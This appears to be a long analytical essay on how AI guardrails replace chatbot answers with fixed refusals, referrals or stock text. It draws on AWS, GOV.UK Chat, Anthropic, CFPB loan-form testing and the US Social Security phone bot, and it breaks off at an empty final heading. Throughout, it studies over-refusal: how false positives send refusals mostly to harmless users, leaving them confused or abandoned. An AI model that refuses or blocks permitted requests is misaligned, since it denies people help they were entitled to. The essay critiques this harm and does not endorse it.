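# The costs to users when AI answers are replaced by pre-approved responses

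## What happens when an AI answer is replaced by fixed text

A chatbot built on a large language model, a program that composes text from patterns in its training data, can write a different answer for every person who asks. Organisations that offer such chatbots to the public usually add automated checks, often called guardrails. They also write a safe default, the fixed text that replaces a withheld answer, such as a refusal or a phone number. Such a system fails closed, which means that it withholds its normal output when a check flags a problem, breaks down or gives no clear result. A system that fails open lets the output through in those cases.

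Whether a fixed response is safe for the person who receives it depends on what they asked, how well they understand the response, and where else they can get help.

### One request, two checks

A shopkeeper might ask a chatbot which shoplifting methods to look out for. *OR-Bench* (2024), a set of prompts that tests for over-refusal (refusing requests that a model should answer), includes this question among its examples of borderline requests that deserve an answer. If the chatbot runs on Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) hosting service for language models, its operator writes the message for blocked prompts before anyone uses the chatbot, as AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes.

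The shopkeeper's question then goes through the sequence described in AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. The system checks the question against all of the operator's policies in parallel: content filters, forbidden topics, banned words and personal data. If the question violates any of them, the system discards the model's output and returns the operator's message. Otherwise, the system checks the model's answer too, and delivers it unaltered if it passes. A list of common shoplifting tricks could well fail this second check even though the question passed, and the operator's message would then replace it. If the problem is a piece of personal data, the system can mask that piece and deliver the rest.

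Systems check questions and answers in different ways. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for public services, rejects a question if simple pattern matching finds an email address, phone number or card number, according to the 2025 transparency record from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry. It calls a language model again to check each drafted answer against a list of rules, as *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* explains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses safeguard classifiers, which are separate, smaller programs that check requests and answers and can block or replace them. These also check files, search results and stored memory, so content the user never typed can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The user may then not know what to change.

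Operators decide how sensitive the check is and how much to explain to users when it blocks an answer. On AWS's "high" setting, a content filter blocks material even when it has low confidence that the material is harmful, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. When the GOV.UK Chat team designed its check on answers in July 2024, it considered telling users which rule a draft had broken, but settled on a single general message. The team had a pilot to launch, and it acknowledged in its design record, *Output guardrails* (2024), that these messages would at first be less well designed than the rest of the service. I suspect teams often write the fixed text last.

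A guardrail can also fail, for example by timing out before it returns a result, so someone has to decide in advance what happens then. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a software vendor's guide, recommends failing closed (blocking the answer) for safety and failing open (letting it through) for the user's experience, but this doesn't resolve the choice when the two goals conflict.

### From files to people

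Failing closed is an old rule of computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for protecting information in computers, and credited E. Glaser with suggesting the idea in 1965. Under this principle, a system denies access unless there is explicit permission to grant it. They favored this approach largely because people soon notice when a faulty system refuses someone it should admit, while a fault that admits someone it should refuse can go unnoticed in normal use.

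The rule assumes that denying a request does no harm, an assumption Massacci made explicit in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*. If Alice asks for a file and the system refuses, she has the same information as before, which cannot be bad as long as the system's purpose is the use of information. But software now also controls physical things, and there a denial can leave someone without control of a process that is already going wrong. Massacci's examples include a Finnish heating system that lost its internet connection in an attack and kept rebooting in failed attempts to restore it, until the heating went off in freezing weather. In the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, the pilots tried to override software that was acting on faulty sensor readings, but the override failed.

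A chatbot's refusal can harm a user even though she knows no less than before. When a system denies Alice access to a file, she probably knows what the file is, that the system refused her, and which administrator to call. Someone who asks a government chatbot whether she can still appeal a decision may know none of these things. She may mistake a stock paragraph for the answer to her question, or the deadline may get closer while she looks elsewhere. Mistaken refusals are also less likely to come to light, because a person who cannot tell that a refusal was a mistake has little reason to report it.

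US security vocabulary has separate terms for failing safely and for denying access on failure. NIST, the US standards agency, uses *fail safe* in its glossary for shutdowns that prevent damage to specified data, property and life, even if the failure compromises security. The rule that a failing component should deny access is called *secure failure* in the federal control text reproduced on myctrl.tools. An electric door that fails open by unlocking during a fire is fail-safe in the glossary's sense.

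### What the person gets instead

Safe defaults come in several forms, and they leave the reader with quite different amounts to go on.

- A refusal sentence is the barest. In an example from Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, developer documentation from a business software company, the whole answer is "Blocked due to policy violation." The accompanying data records that a violence filter fired on the request. The sentence itself leaves that out.
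- A referral is a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation. The number 988, the US crisis line, is the familiar case.
- A stock FAQ answer is a paragraph written for a common question and sent to anyone whose question resembles it. A man who asks why his payment stopped might get the paragraph on when payments arrive.
- A standard notice is a form letter or form paragraph, such as a lender's notice of refusal with a reason picked from a list.
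- Untranslated text goes out when no approved translation exists, as when a hospital hands an English instruction sheet to a patient who reads only Vietnamese.

A model can also include the same material in a reply it writes for a particular user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. A fixed referral would contain little besides the 988 number, but this reply first responds to his fear and offers steps to calm the panic, then mentions 988 and ends with a question to him.

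Operators can respond to a flagged request in ways other than fixed text. GOV.UK Chat, built by the Government Digital Service (GDS), gives partial answers where government guidance does not fully cover a question and points the user to the nearest relevant pages (GDS, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). A related practice, partial compliance, is to give general information and leave out the specific or actionable part.

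A blocked request can also go to a fallback model, which is less capable than the main one. When a biology classifier fires on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, and the user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the reply. The user may still get no answer, because the fallback model has its own safeguards and outside developers who build on Fable 5 have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, their software receives only a signal that the model stopped, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The developer then decides what the end user sees.

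The operator can also transfer the conversation to a person. This is the most expensive option, and it helps only if someone is available to respond.

### Why organisations choose fixed text

Replacing an AI answer with fixed text prevents hallucination, in which a model presents incorrect information as fact. GDS warned in *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that any product built on current language models can hallucinate. Fixed text may be out of date or may have been wrong from the start, but it will not make up a new benefit rule for one user. After two years of pilots, GDS concluded that when the published guidance doesn't fully answer a question, a partial answer or none is better than a misleading one. That seems right to me for a government, because people act on official information and may have to repay money if it was wrong.

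Fixed text also allows a lawyer or clinician to approve every word before anyone receives it, a translator to translate it once, and researchers to test it on readers and revise it. If a user later complains, the operator knows exactly what the user saw. Users also cannot change the wording of a stored response with manipulative prompts. By contrast, security assessments found GOV.UK Chat resilient but, according to DSIT, could not guarantee that every attempt to manipulate it would fail.

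Timing is another argument for crude safeguards, because the realistic alternative is sometimes no service at all. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing many were harmless, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic used a fallback model in that case, but the argument also applies to fixed text.

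Reviewers approve the text without seeing the person who will receive it, so they cannot check whether it fits that person's question. Whether the text is useful therefore depends a good deal on who is likely to receive it.

### Who sees the default

A false positive is a harmless request or answer that a safeguard treats as harmful. Because harmful requests are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most people who see the fixed text asked for nothing harmful.

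Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, each from a different person, and 1,000 of them are harmful. When a classifier flags a message as harmful, fixed text replaces the AI's answer. The classifier correctly flags 95% of the harmful messages, which is 950, and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Fixed text goes to 10,940 people, 9,990 of whom (91%) sent harmless messages. In general, if p is the share of messages that are harmful, r the share of those that the classifier flags and f the false-positive rate, the share of fixed responses that go to harmless messages is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp].

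The example uses a realistically low rate. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, half the rate assumed here. At that rate, about 95% of the same classifier's flags would be false. OpenAI compared the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and it accepted some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

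A 1% false-positive rate is also realistic, though published rates vary widely. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a classifier called HERALD wrongly flagged under 1.5% of harmless prompts on average across seven test sets. It flagged no mathematics or code prompts, but it flagged about 3% to 6% of prompts in Alpaca, depending on the underlying model. Alpaca is a collection of everyday instructions, which are closer to what the public types into a chatbot. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives much lower average false-positive rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for its check on answers, measured on five sets made up largely of mathematics, coding and science questions. The table changes only the false-positive rate in the example.

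| False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges replaced | Harmless share of all replaced exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 98% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 91% |
| 0.095% | about 950 | 50% |
| 0.04% | about 400 | 30% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 10% |

So most people who see the default will be people it was meant for only if the classifier wrongly flags fewer than about 1 in 1,050 harmless messages. The best results on test sets meet that threshold, but a test on school mathematics cannot show whether they would hold for messages from members of the public who are worried, hurried or prone to misspelling. Operators can find out before anyone gets hurt. AWS, for example, offers a "detect mode" that records what a guardrail would have done without blocking anything.

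Running several checks in a row increases the share of harmless exchanges that are blocked. Splunk calculates that five guardrails, each 90% accurate, would block 41% of legitimate traffic (1 − 0.9⁵, if their errors are independent). Two independent checks, one on the request and one on the answer, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would replace the answer in nearly 2% of harmless exchanges.

The safeguard may still be justified, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. In the original example, it replaces between ten and eleven harmless exchanges for each harmful one. That is worthwhile if the harmful exchange would have helped somebody build a weapon, but not if it would have produced a rude joke. Developers seldom measure the harm done by false positives. In *Say No Too Often*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 40 papers on over-refusal and found that evaluations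 overlook how users perceive a refusal, and that users can have vastly different experiences at the same over-refusal rate.

### Three harms

Loss of comprehension occurs when a person receives the text but cannot find, explain or act on what it says, which are the abilities a comprehension test measures. It can occur even when the words are short and easy to read. A user who had asked about a late payment could not tell from "Blocked due to policy violation" whether she had done something wrong, the system had misinterpreted her question, or the answer was no.

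Abandonment means that the person stops seeking help before the problem is solved. Operators can easily miss it because a conversation that ends right after a stock answer looks much the same in the records whether the user got what she needed or gave up. Resolution means that somebody or something solved the problem. To learn whether that happened, an operator usually has to look beyond the conversation, to a survey, a later phone call, or whether the user filed a claim.

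A rule has a disparate impact when it applies to everyone but burdens one group more than another, whatever the intention. The check can cause this if a classifier flags one dialect or language more often than others. The default can also cause it, even when the classifier treats every group equally. Suppose one in ten of the 9,990 people wrongly flagged in the example cannot read English, and the default exists only in English. Those 999 people receive a message they cannot read, yet an audit of the classifier finds no problem because it wrongly flags them at the same 1% rate as everyone else.

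## Standard loan notices and what readers understand

US lenders were sending customers fixed text long before they used chatbots. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to describe the loan on a set form and requires any lender that rejects an applicant to give reasons. Many lenders take their wording for both from forms published by a regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB tested the mortgage forms on hundreds of readers before adopting them, which is more testing than most fixed text gets.

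### Why lenders copy model forms

The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to disclose what a loan will cost, and for many loans they may write the disclosure themselves. But the Act treats a lender that properly uses the regulator's model form as having complied with the disclosure rules, apart from the numbers it fills in. A lender that writes a clearer version has to persuade a court that the version meets the Act if a borrower sues. Since the borrower gets most of the benefit of clearer wording while the lender carries the legal risk, a sensible lender copies the form even if its customers find it confusing.

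In its *Supplementary Supporting Statement for TILA-RESPA Integration*, the CFPB proposed its combined mortgage disclosures as standard forms, which lenders must use, for loans covered by both the Truth in Lending Act and a 1974 law on the costs of buying a home. For loans covered only by the Truth in Lending Act, they would be model forms, which are optional.

A badly worded line in the regulator's form reaches the customers of every lender that uses it, and so does an improvement, so it is worth spending money to test the form.

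### The 2013 mortgage test

Borrowers used to receive overlapping forms. After applying, they got a Truth in Lending disclosure and an estimate of closing costs, and near closing they got a second Truth in Lending disclosure and a settlement statement. In 2010 Congress told the CFPB to combine them. The agency and its contractor, Kleimann Communication Group, drafted two replacements, the Loan Estimate and the Closing Disclosure, and revised them over ten rounds of small-scale testing. *Know Before You Owe* (Kleimann Communication Group, 2013) reports the controlled experiment in which they then compared the old and new forms.

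The experiment tested 858 people in 20 locations across the continental United States. Each person saw only the old forms or only the new ones, for either a fixed-rate or an adjustable-rate loan. Some of the loans had awkward features such as interest-only payments. In a supervised session of about an hour, participants chose between two offers and explained their choice, answered questions about one offer, and then compared that offer with the changed final terms. The main analysis scored answers to 39 of the 48 questions as right or wrong.

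| Task | Questions | Correct with old forms | Correct with new forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two loan offers | 8 | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| Understand one offer | 16 | 70.0% | 80.5% |
| Compare an offer with the final terms | 8 | 54.9% | 69.0% |
| Understand the final terms | 7 | 42.1% | 68.5% |
| All tasks | 39 | 59.3% | 76.2% |

Readers answered about 23 of the 39 questions correctly with the old forms and about 30 with the new ones. The scoring slightly overstates the new forms' advantage, because some questions depended on earlier ones and a reader could lose two points for a single wrong answer. On the 29 questions that everyone had to answer, the gap was 14.8 percentage points instead of 16.9, which is still large.

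The gain varied a lot by topic. Readers of the old forms already did well on interest rates (81.9%), and the new forms added less than five points. Scores on the loan amount rose from 44.4% to 79.6%. Scores on closing costs rose by only 6.4 points, and the old forms did significantly better on one question about them, the only such result in the study. Ten earlier rounds of testing had not revealed this fault. The CFPB studied the wrong answers, changed the form and tested the change on more consumers before it issued the final rule.

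Inexperienced borrowers gained about as much from the new forms as experienced ones did, and the advantage was between 13.8 and 17.8 points in every subgroup of borrower and loan. This is encouraging, but "inexperienced" here meant someone who had not bought or refinanced a home in the past five years and intended to do so within two, and such a person may read very well. The published summary breaks scores down by familiarity with mortgages but not by reading ability, which matters more for a chatbot open to the public.

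There are no comparable scores for Spanish readers. The CFPB tried early Spanish drafts on Spanish speakers, found that the problems lay mostly in the translation rather than the layout, and put off further work until the English design was finished. It then ran four rounds of small-scale Spanish testing between October 2012 and July 2013. In a later account published by STC, a society for technical writers, the contractor reported seven rounds in Spanish and English after the main study. Rounds like these can catch a misleading phrase, but they cannot show whether Spanish readers ended up understanding as much as English readers. The same question arises with translated medical instructions.

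The headline result should be discounted a little, because Kleimann had helped design the forms it tested and the CFPB team wrote the answer key. Participants also worked in a quiet room with nothing else to do, and Kleimann itself doubts how far the scores would carry over to noisier places. These problems should affect the comparison between forms less than the absolute scores, since both groups sat in the same rooms and answered the same questions. Even with the better form and an hour to use it, people got nearly a quarter of the answers wrong.

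The CFPB is reviewing the rule behind the forms. It asked for comments in July 2026, following a March executive order on mortgage credit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues RFI on TRID Rule Rescission and Reverse Mortgages* (2026). Much of the request concerns whether waiting periods delay closings, and it did not change what lenders must do, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Weighs Changes To TRID Timing And Mortgage Rescission Rules*.

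### When no box fits the reason

Standard text is harder to write for a denial notice than for a mortgage form. The form describes a loan offer, but the notice has to explain a decision about one person in words written for everyone.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give specific reasons when it refuses an application, closes an account or makes its terms worse. Congress wanted applicants to be able to correct a mistake or improve their credit, and it expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. The CFPB's sample form lists common reasons to tick and leaves a space for any other. The listed reasons include "unable to verify income" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", as quoted in *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), a post on the law-firm blog Consumer Financial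 Services Law Monitor.

This arrangement works less well for machine-learning models, which can score data that no box covers, such as where a customer shops. They can also be so complex that the lender does not know which inputs led to a rejection. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular addressed to enforcement agencies, takes the view that a lender may not use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving accurate reasons. Some lenders run a second method afterwards to estimate which inputs mattered. The circular warns that these estimates only approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to check them.

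A year later, the Bureau explained in *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) that the sample form's tick-box list protects a lender only if the ticked reasons are specific and are the principal reasons for the decision. If a lender considers only references from banks, for example, it should write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick the nearest box, "insufficient credit references". A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of the kind of shop she uses would probably have to name the kind of shop, because "purchasing history" is too vague.

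Industry lawyers had a fair complaint about this. The Bureau's own form uses broad phrases, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor observed, while the examples in the 2023 circular demanded far more detail about unusual data than the form asks for about ordinary credit records. A lender that had copied the official wording in good faith could reasonably wonder how much legal protection it had. But a broad phrase does less harm when the reader can guess the specific reason. Someone with an unpaid card bill probably knows which debt "delinquent obligations" refers to, but an applicant whom a model marked down for her job would be unlikely to guess that reason.

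The circular uses that case. Suppose a freelance sound engineer applies for a car loan and the lender's model rejects her application because of her occupation, even though her income would have been enough.

| | Stock reason | Specific reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the notice | "Insufficient projected income" | "Occupation: freelance sound engineer" |
| What she will probably conclude | She earns too little | The lender counts her line of work against her |
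| What she can do | Take extra work, or save for a bigger deposit and apply again | Check that the lender recorded her job correctly, or look for a lender that does not score occupation |
| Chance that it helps | Poor, because the model will still count her occupation | Better, because she is dealing with the actual obstacle |

The stock reason is easier to accept because it sounds like an ordinary reason for refusing a loan. The applicant has no cause to question it, and she could spend months trying to fix a problem she does not have. The specific reason is also incomplete, since the law does not require the lender to explain how or why her occupation counted.

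The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars, which were among 67 documents it cancelled in May 2025. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025) gives general reasons. The Bureau now wants to issue guidance only where it reduces the burden on companies, is cutting back enforcement, and doubts that anyone needs to rely on the old documents. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but its *Withdrawn Guidance* list still included the 2022 circular in mid-2026. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), by Andrew Liput, who runs a mortgage-security firm, describes a new CFPB circular of May 2026 with much the same message. The Bureau's own summary of its recent actions does not include one, so lenders should not count on it.

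The duty to give the true reason survives, because the circulars did not create it. The statute, the regulation and the regulation's official interpretations did not change, according to an analysis by the non-profit National Consumer Law Center (NCLC (2025)). The warning against ticking the closest box comes from the regulation itself, which state authorities and private plaintiffs can still rely on. But it is now less likely that anyone will check. The Bureau has said that it will not prioritise action against firms that ignore the withdrawn guidance, and the CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page describes a rule of May 2026 that removed denial reasons from the data it collects on small-business loans. Another rule, issued that April, left denial notices alone but stated that the Act does not recognise disparate impact. If the sound engineer suspects that occupation stands in for sex or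 race, she or he would now find it much harder to bring a federal complaint based only on unequal effects.

### What makes legal prose hard

Wording can also make correct content hard to understand. To find out which features make legal writing difficult, Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson compared a large collection of contracts with nine other kinds of English in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022). Rare words, passive verbs, odd capital letters and centre-embedded clauses appeared far more often in the contracts. A centre-embedded clause sits in the middle of another one, as in "The applicant whose account the lender that bought the debt closed may appeal." The reader has to remember "the applicant" through two other clauses before learning what the applicant may do.

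Three researchers ran two experiments in which 184 people read contract excerpts in legal style and in a plainer style with the same content. Readers remembered and understood less of the legal style, including readers with more experience, and centre-embedding hurt recall more than the other features did. A plainer notice is fairly easy to write: "The lender that bought the debt closed your account. You may appeal." *Even lawyers do not like legalese*, a 2023 study by the same researchers, found that lawyers also understood the plain versions better and judged them just as enforceable. This weakens the usual defence of legal style, that it is legally more precise.

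Chatbot refusals mostly avoid these faults. They are short and use common words and no nested clauses. More often, they are easy to read but leave out what the user needs, as in the sound engineer's case.

### What a readability score measures

Many organisations judge their standard texts with a readability formula. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which Peter Kincaid and colleagues fitted in 1975 to the reading performance of US Navy personnel. It estimates the American school grade that a reader needs:

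Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The stock refusal "Sorry, I can't help with that. Please try again." has 9 words, 2 sentences and 11 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 4.5 + 11.8 × 1.22 − 15.59, or about 0.6, which would suit a child in the first year of school.

The grade depends only on sentence length and word length. Shuffling the words within each sentence into nonsense leaves it at 0.6, and so does changing "can't" to "can", which reverses the meaning. The grade also doesn't measure whether the reader knows what "that" refers to, or whether trying again could ever work.

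Suppose an applicant asks a lender's chatbot why the lender turned her down, and it replies, "I can't see why we refused your loan. Ask us for the reasons within 60 days." This reply gives her a next step and a deadline (US lenders that leave the reasons out of a denial notice must supply them to applicants who ask within 60 days). It scores 2.3, so a team editing for the lowest reading grade would choose the useless version instead. The same team might also change "Blocked due to policy violation", which scores 10.0, to "You broke a rule", which scores −2.2 but is false for everyone the filter stopped by mistake.

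A high score is still a useful warning, since long sentences and long words slow people down. But finding out whether readers understand a text requires asking them questions about it, as the CFPB did.

### How well adults read

Many readers of public notices struggle with longer texts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies for its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills. On average across its member countries, 26% scored at Level 1 or below in literacy, compared with 28% in the United States. People at Level 1 can follow a short text or a list and find clearly marked information. They have difficulty combining several pieces of information or ignoring material that only looks relevant.

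If the 9,990 people wrongly flagged in the earlier chatbot example read as well as US adults in general, about 2,800 of them would be at Level 1 or below. Most could probably find a phone number in a two-line message, but they would find it much harder to work out from a general paragraph whether it applied to their own case. The survey tested Americans in English, so this group also includes people who read well in another language. A translation would help them more than a simpler English text.

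### Simplifying standard texts with AI

Language models can rewrite a notice for such readers in seconds, and recent trials give some idea of the benefits and risks. In the largest, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or AI-simplified texts and then tested their comprehension. Readers of the simplified versions got 3.9 percentage points more answers right. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical papers but only 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law, well below the 16.9 points that the CFPB's redesign achieved. The comparison is rough because the Google trial and the CFPB's test used different texts and questions. One likely reason for the gap is that the redesign changed which facts appeared and how they were ordered and grouped, while the AI mostly reworded existing sentences.

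Consent forms have had less testing on actual readers. Shi and colleagues (2025) had a model write the key-information section of consent forms for four clinical trials, and asked eight evaluators to compare the results with sections written by people. Accuracy and completeness were similar. The evaluators rated the AI text at 91% for understandability and the human text at 67%, although the two were close in reading level, at grades 8.0 and 8.4. The evaluators were clinical researchers and other specialists, though, so their ratings are a poor guide to what a worried patient would understand.

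A German trial of cancer patients' scan reports is more informative about error rates. Prucker and colleagues (2025) gave 200 patients either the radiologist's report or an AI-simplified version. Patients read the simplified reports much faster and found them easier to understand. Doctors who checked the AI's drafts found factual errors in 6% and omissions in 7%, and corrected them before any patient saw them.

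Whether a rate like that is tolerable depends on when the model simplifies the notice. If it simplifies a standard notice once, a lawyer can correct the draft and every later reader gets the corrected text. If it simplifies each notice as it goes out, unchecked, a 6% rate would put factual errors into 600 of every 10,000 notices, and the readers who most need the simple version are the least able to catch them by reading the original. The organisation would also no longer know in advance what people would receive, which was its main reason for using fixed text.

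### Whether anyone reads it

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure rarely improves people's decisions, however plainly it is written. Reading each form takes attention that people would rather give to other things, and they meet so many forms that studying them all would be absurd. Simplifying the forms doesn't solve the problem, in their view, because the choices are so complicated that a form short enough to use leaves out things that matter. Many people also lack the background to use a fact even when they understand it. Lawmakers keep adding disclosures anyway, because a new form costs the government almost nothing and looks like action.

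The mortgage experiment shows that wording and layout can greatly change what people understand, for both beginners and experienced borrowers, and on loans with difficult features. But the participants had agreed to spend an hour reading, so the experiment doesn't show how many borrowers read the forms at home, or whether those who do choose better loans.

Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse (2011) ran a field experiment at a national chain of payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans to be repaid from the borrower's next wage. Some customers received their loan with a short display of how the fees add up in dollars if they keep renewing. Over the next four months, they took out about 11% fewer loans than other customers. So a brief text can change what people do when it answers a question they face at the moment of borrowing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly point out that most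 of the borrowing went on as before.

Their complaint about the number of forms applies less to a loan denial or a chatbot's refusal. A reader who has just asked for something wants to know what happened, so she will probably read two lines. Their point about background knowledge still fully applies. The sound engineer who learns that her occupation counted against her still has to find out which lenders ignore occupation. Better wording won't tell her that unless the notice also includes a place to ask.

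## The US Social Security phone bot and callers who give up

The Social Security Administration (SSA), the US federal agency that pays pensions and disability benefits, runs a national 800 number that received about 94 million calls in the year to September 2025. Automated systems handled slightly more of them than employees did. Mistakes on this line can be costly because many callers have little money to spare. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* cites a survey in which more than a third of recipients said they could not afford necessities such as food, clothing or housing without their benefits.

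### Seventy-four stock answers

The Social Security Administration's phone line has a conversational bot that answers 74 frequently asked questions, according to an audit by the agency's inspector general, *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (SSA OIG, 2025). A caller says what she wants and the software picks a stored answer. Automated menus handle routine jobs such as replacing a Medicare card or checking on a claim. During business hours a caller can ask for an employee instead, and if the expected wait is over five minutes, the system offers to call her back.

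The bot can only choose among 74 fixed answers. It can choose the wrong one, and for many questions none of them will be right. It can then tell the caller that it has no answer, transfer the call, or play the closest match. It could also ask a clarifying question first, as GOV.UK Chat does. Playing the closest match keeps the call away from staff, but the caller has to work out that she heard the answer to a different question.

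In 2025, John McGing, a former SSA employee in Maryland, called on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments, which are benefits paid in error that the government may later reclaim. Whatever he said, the bot gave generic answers, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached an employee only when the bot malfunctioned.

KFF Health News found similar complaints on the agency's Facebook page. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, told the outlet that her team had worked on such a bot but wanted to clean up the policy data behind it before launch. Kathleen Romig, another former official, had heard from a former executive that the agency used its stock FAQ answers without adapting them to individual situations. This evidence is thin, consisting of one detailed call, some self-selected complaints, and the views of former officials, partly secondhand.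 But it fits what one would expect from a bot that has only 74 answers for a much wider range of questions.

### What happened to 94 million calls

The inspector general's December 2025 audit covers the whole phone line. Senator Elizabeth Warren requested it after the agency changed which phone statistics it published.

| Outcome | Calls | What the agency counts |
|---|---|---|
| Handled by automation | 34.7 million | The caller got an automated response or completed a task, and did not go on to an employee |
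| Handled by an employee | 33.1 million | 23.8 million callbacks and 9.3 million calls from people who waited on hold |
| Abandoned | About 23 million | Mostly calls that ended in the queue for an employee, plus some that ended in the automated system |
| Busy message | About 3 million | All queues were full and a message told the caller to try later |

The agency adds the first two rows and reports 68 million callers served, 65% more than the year before. That figure is for calls rather than individual callers, so someone who phones three times about one problem and gets a response each time counts three times.

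Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000, which seems to account for the whole increase in calls served. A 65% rise implies that the agency served about 41 million calls in 2024. Automation handled about 3.6 million of those, so employees handled more than 37 million, compared with 33 million in 2025. This comparison is rough because the 2024 figures come from an older phone system and the auditors did not check them. Until April 2025, the agency also counted each automated response rather than each call, so a caller who asked two questions could be counted twice. Still, whether the agency helped more people in 2025 depends almost entirely on whether the automated calls helped callers.

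About 25 million calls ended without service, but the audit does not show that the bot caused this. By the agency's count, 21.3 million of them ended in the queue, after the callers had asked for an employee. The agency calls these "abandoned". The category includes people who hung up while on hold and people who missed three attempts to call them back. It also includes people the agency never called back, because it cancels unfinished callbacks at the end of each day, and the label is unfair to them.

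The timing suggests that staffing and demand affected how many callers gave up. Queue abandonment peaked at 3.4 million calls in January 2025. A new law affecting more than 3.2 million beneficiaries was bringing in extra calls that month, and people who stayed on hold waited an average of 1 hour 40 minutes. Abandonment fell to 911,000 calls in September, after the agency had moved about 1,000 field-office employees a day onto the phones. Busy messages also rose and fell with demand, reaching 29.4% in March compared with an average of about 6% for the year. The audit does not measure whether the bot shortened the queue by dealing with simple questions or lengthened it because callers it hadn't helped tried again.

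Hang-ups inside the automated system are counted separately, and there were 3.8 million from May to September 2025, about one for every seven calls the agency served in those months. (Added to the queue figure, they exceed the audit's total of 23 million abandoned calls, so the categories must overlap or come from different counts.) They include only callers who gave no response and completed no task. A caller who asked a question, heard an irrelevant answer and hung up did give a response, so under the agency's definitions she would seem to count among the 34.7 million callers served by automation.

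### Faster, but for whom?

The audit concluded that service improved during the year, and there is good evidence that it got faster. The agency's main measure, the average speed of answer, fell from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September. Waits on hold and for callbacks also fell.

But the published average makes the waits look much shorter than they were, because it counts anyone who accepts the first callback offer as having waited zero minutes. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* puts the year's average wait on hold at 59 minutes. If 9.3 million people wait 59 minutes and 23.8 million count as zero, the average comes to about 17 minutes, close to the 15.9 the agency reported. The people counted as zero waited an average of 1 hour 49 minutes for their callback.

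Frank Bisignano, the agency's commissioner, told lawmakers that he had the statistics page redesigned to emphasise automated calls over waiting times, which he called "discouraging". In July 2025 the page showed how many calls automation had handled but not how many callers had given up.

None of this settles McGing's complaint. The auditors recalculated the agency's phone statistics and found them accurate, but they did not audit the new phone platform and relied on agency staff to describe what it could do. They also did not check whether the bot's answers fitted the questions. The bot could still have been giving many people irrelevant paragraphs while other callers reached employees faster in September than in January. Some of the speed may even have come from callers who gave up on the bot and never joined the queue.

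The agency's one figure on resolution excludes callers who dealt only with automation. It comes from a post-call survey given only to callers who have spoken to an employee. Of those who answered the question, 87% said that the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. The agency collects feedback from people who dealt only with automation through its website, which is poorly suited to reaching people who chose to phone.

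It is possible to work out how much this gap matters. Suppose that the 87% held for all 33.1 million calls handled by employees, including those whose callers skipped the survey. That makes 28.8 million resolved calls. If *a* is the share of automated calls that solved the caller's problem, the resolved share of all calls is:

(28.8 + 34.7*a*) ÷ 93.5

The result is between 31%, if automation solved nothing, and 68%, if it solved everything. The agency's published figures are not enough to narrow that range. Even 68% is well below 87%, because about a quarter of calls got no service.

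Evidence from other organisations suggests that *a* could be low. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) asked 400 people about a recent customer-service contact. Chatbots had resolved between 34% and 42% of requests, and live agents between 79% and 87%. If *a* were in the chatbots' range, between 43% and 46% of calls to the SSA line would have been resolved. The true figure may well be higher, because the agency's automated calls include simple tasks that a menu can complete, such as ordering a Medicare card.

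### How a hang-up becomes a success

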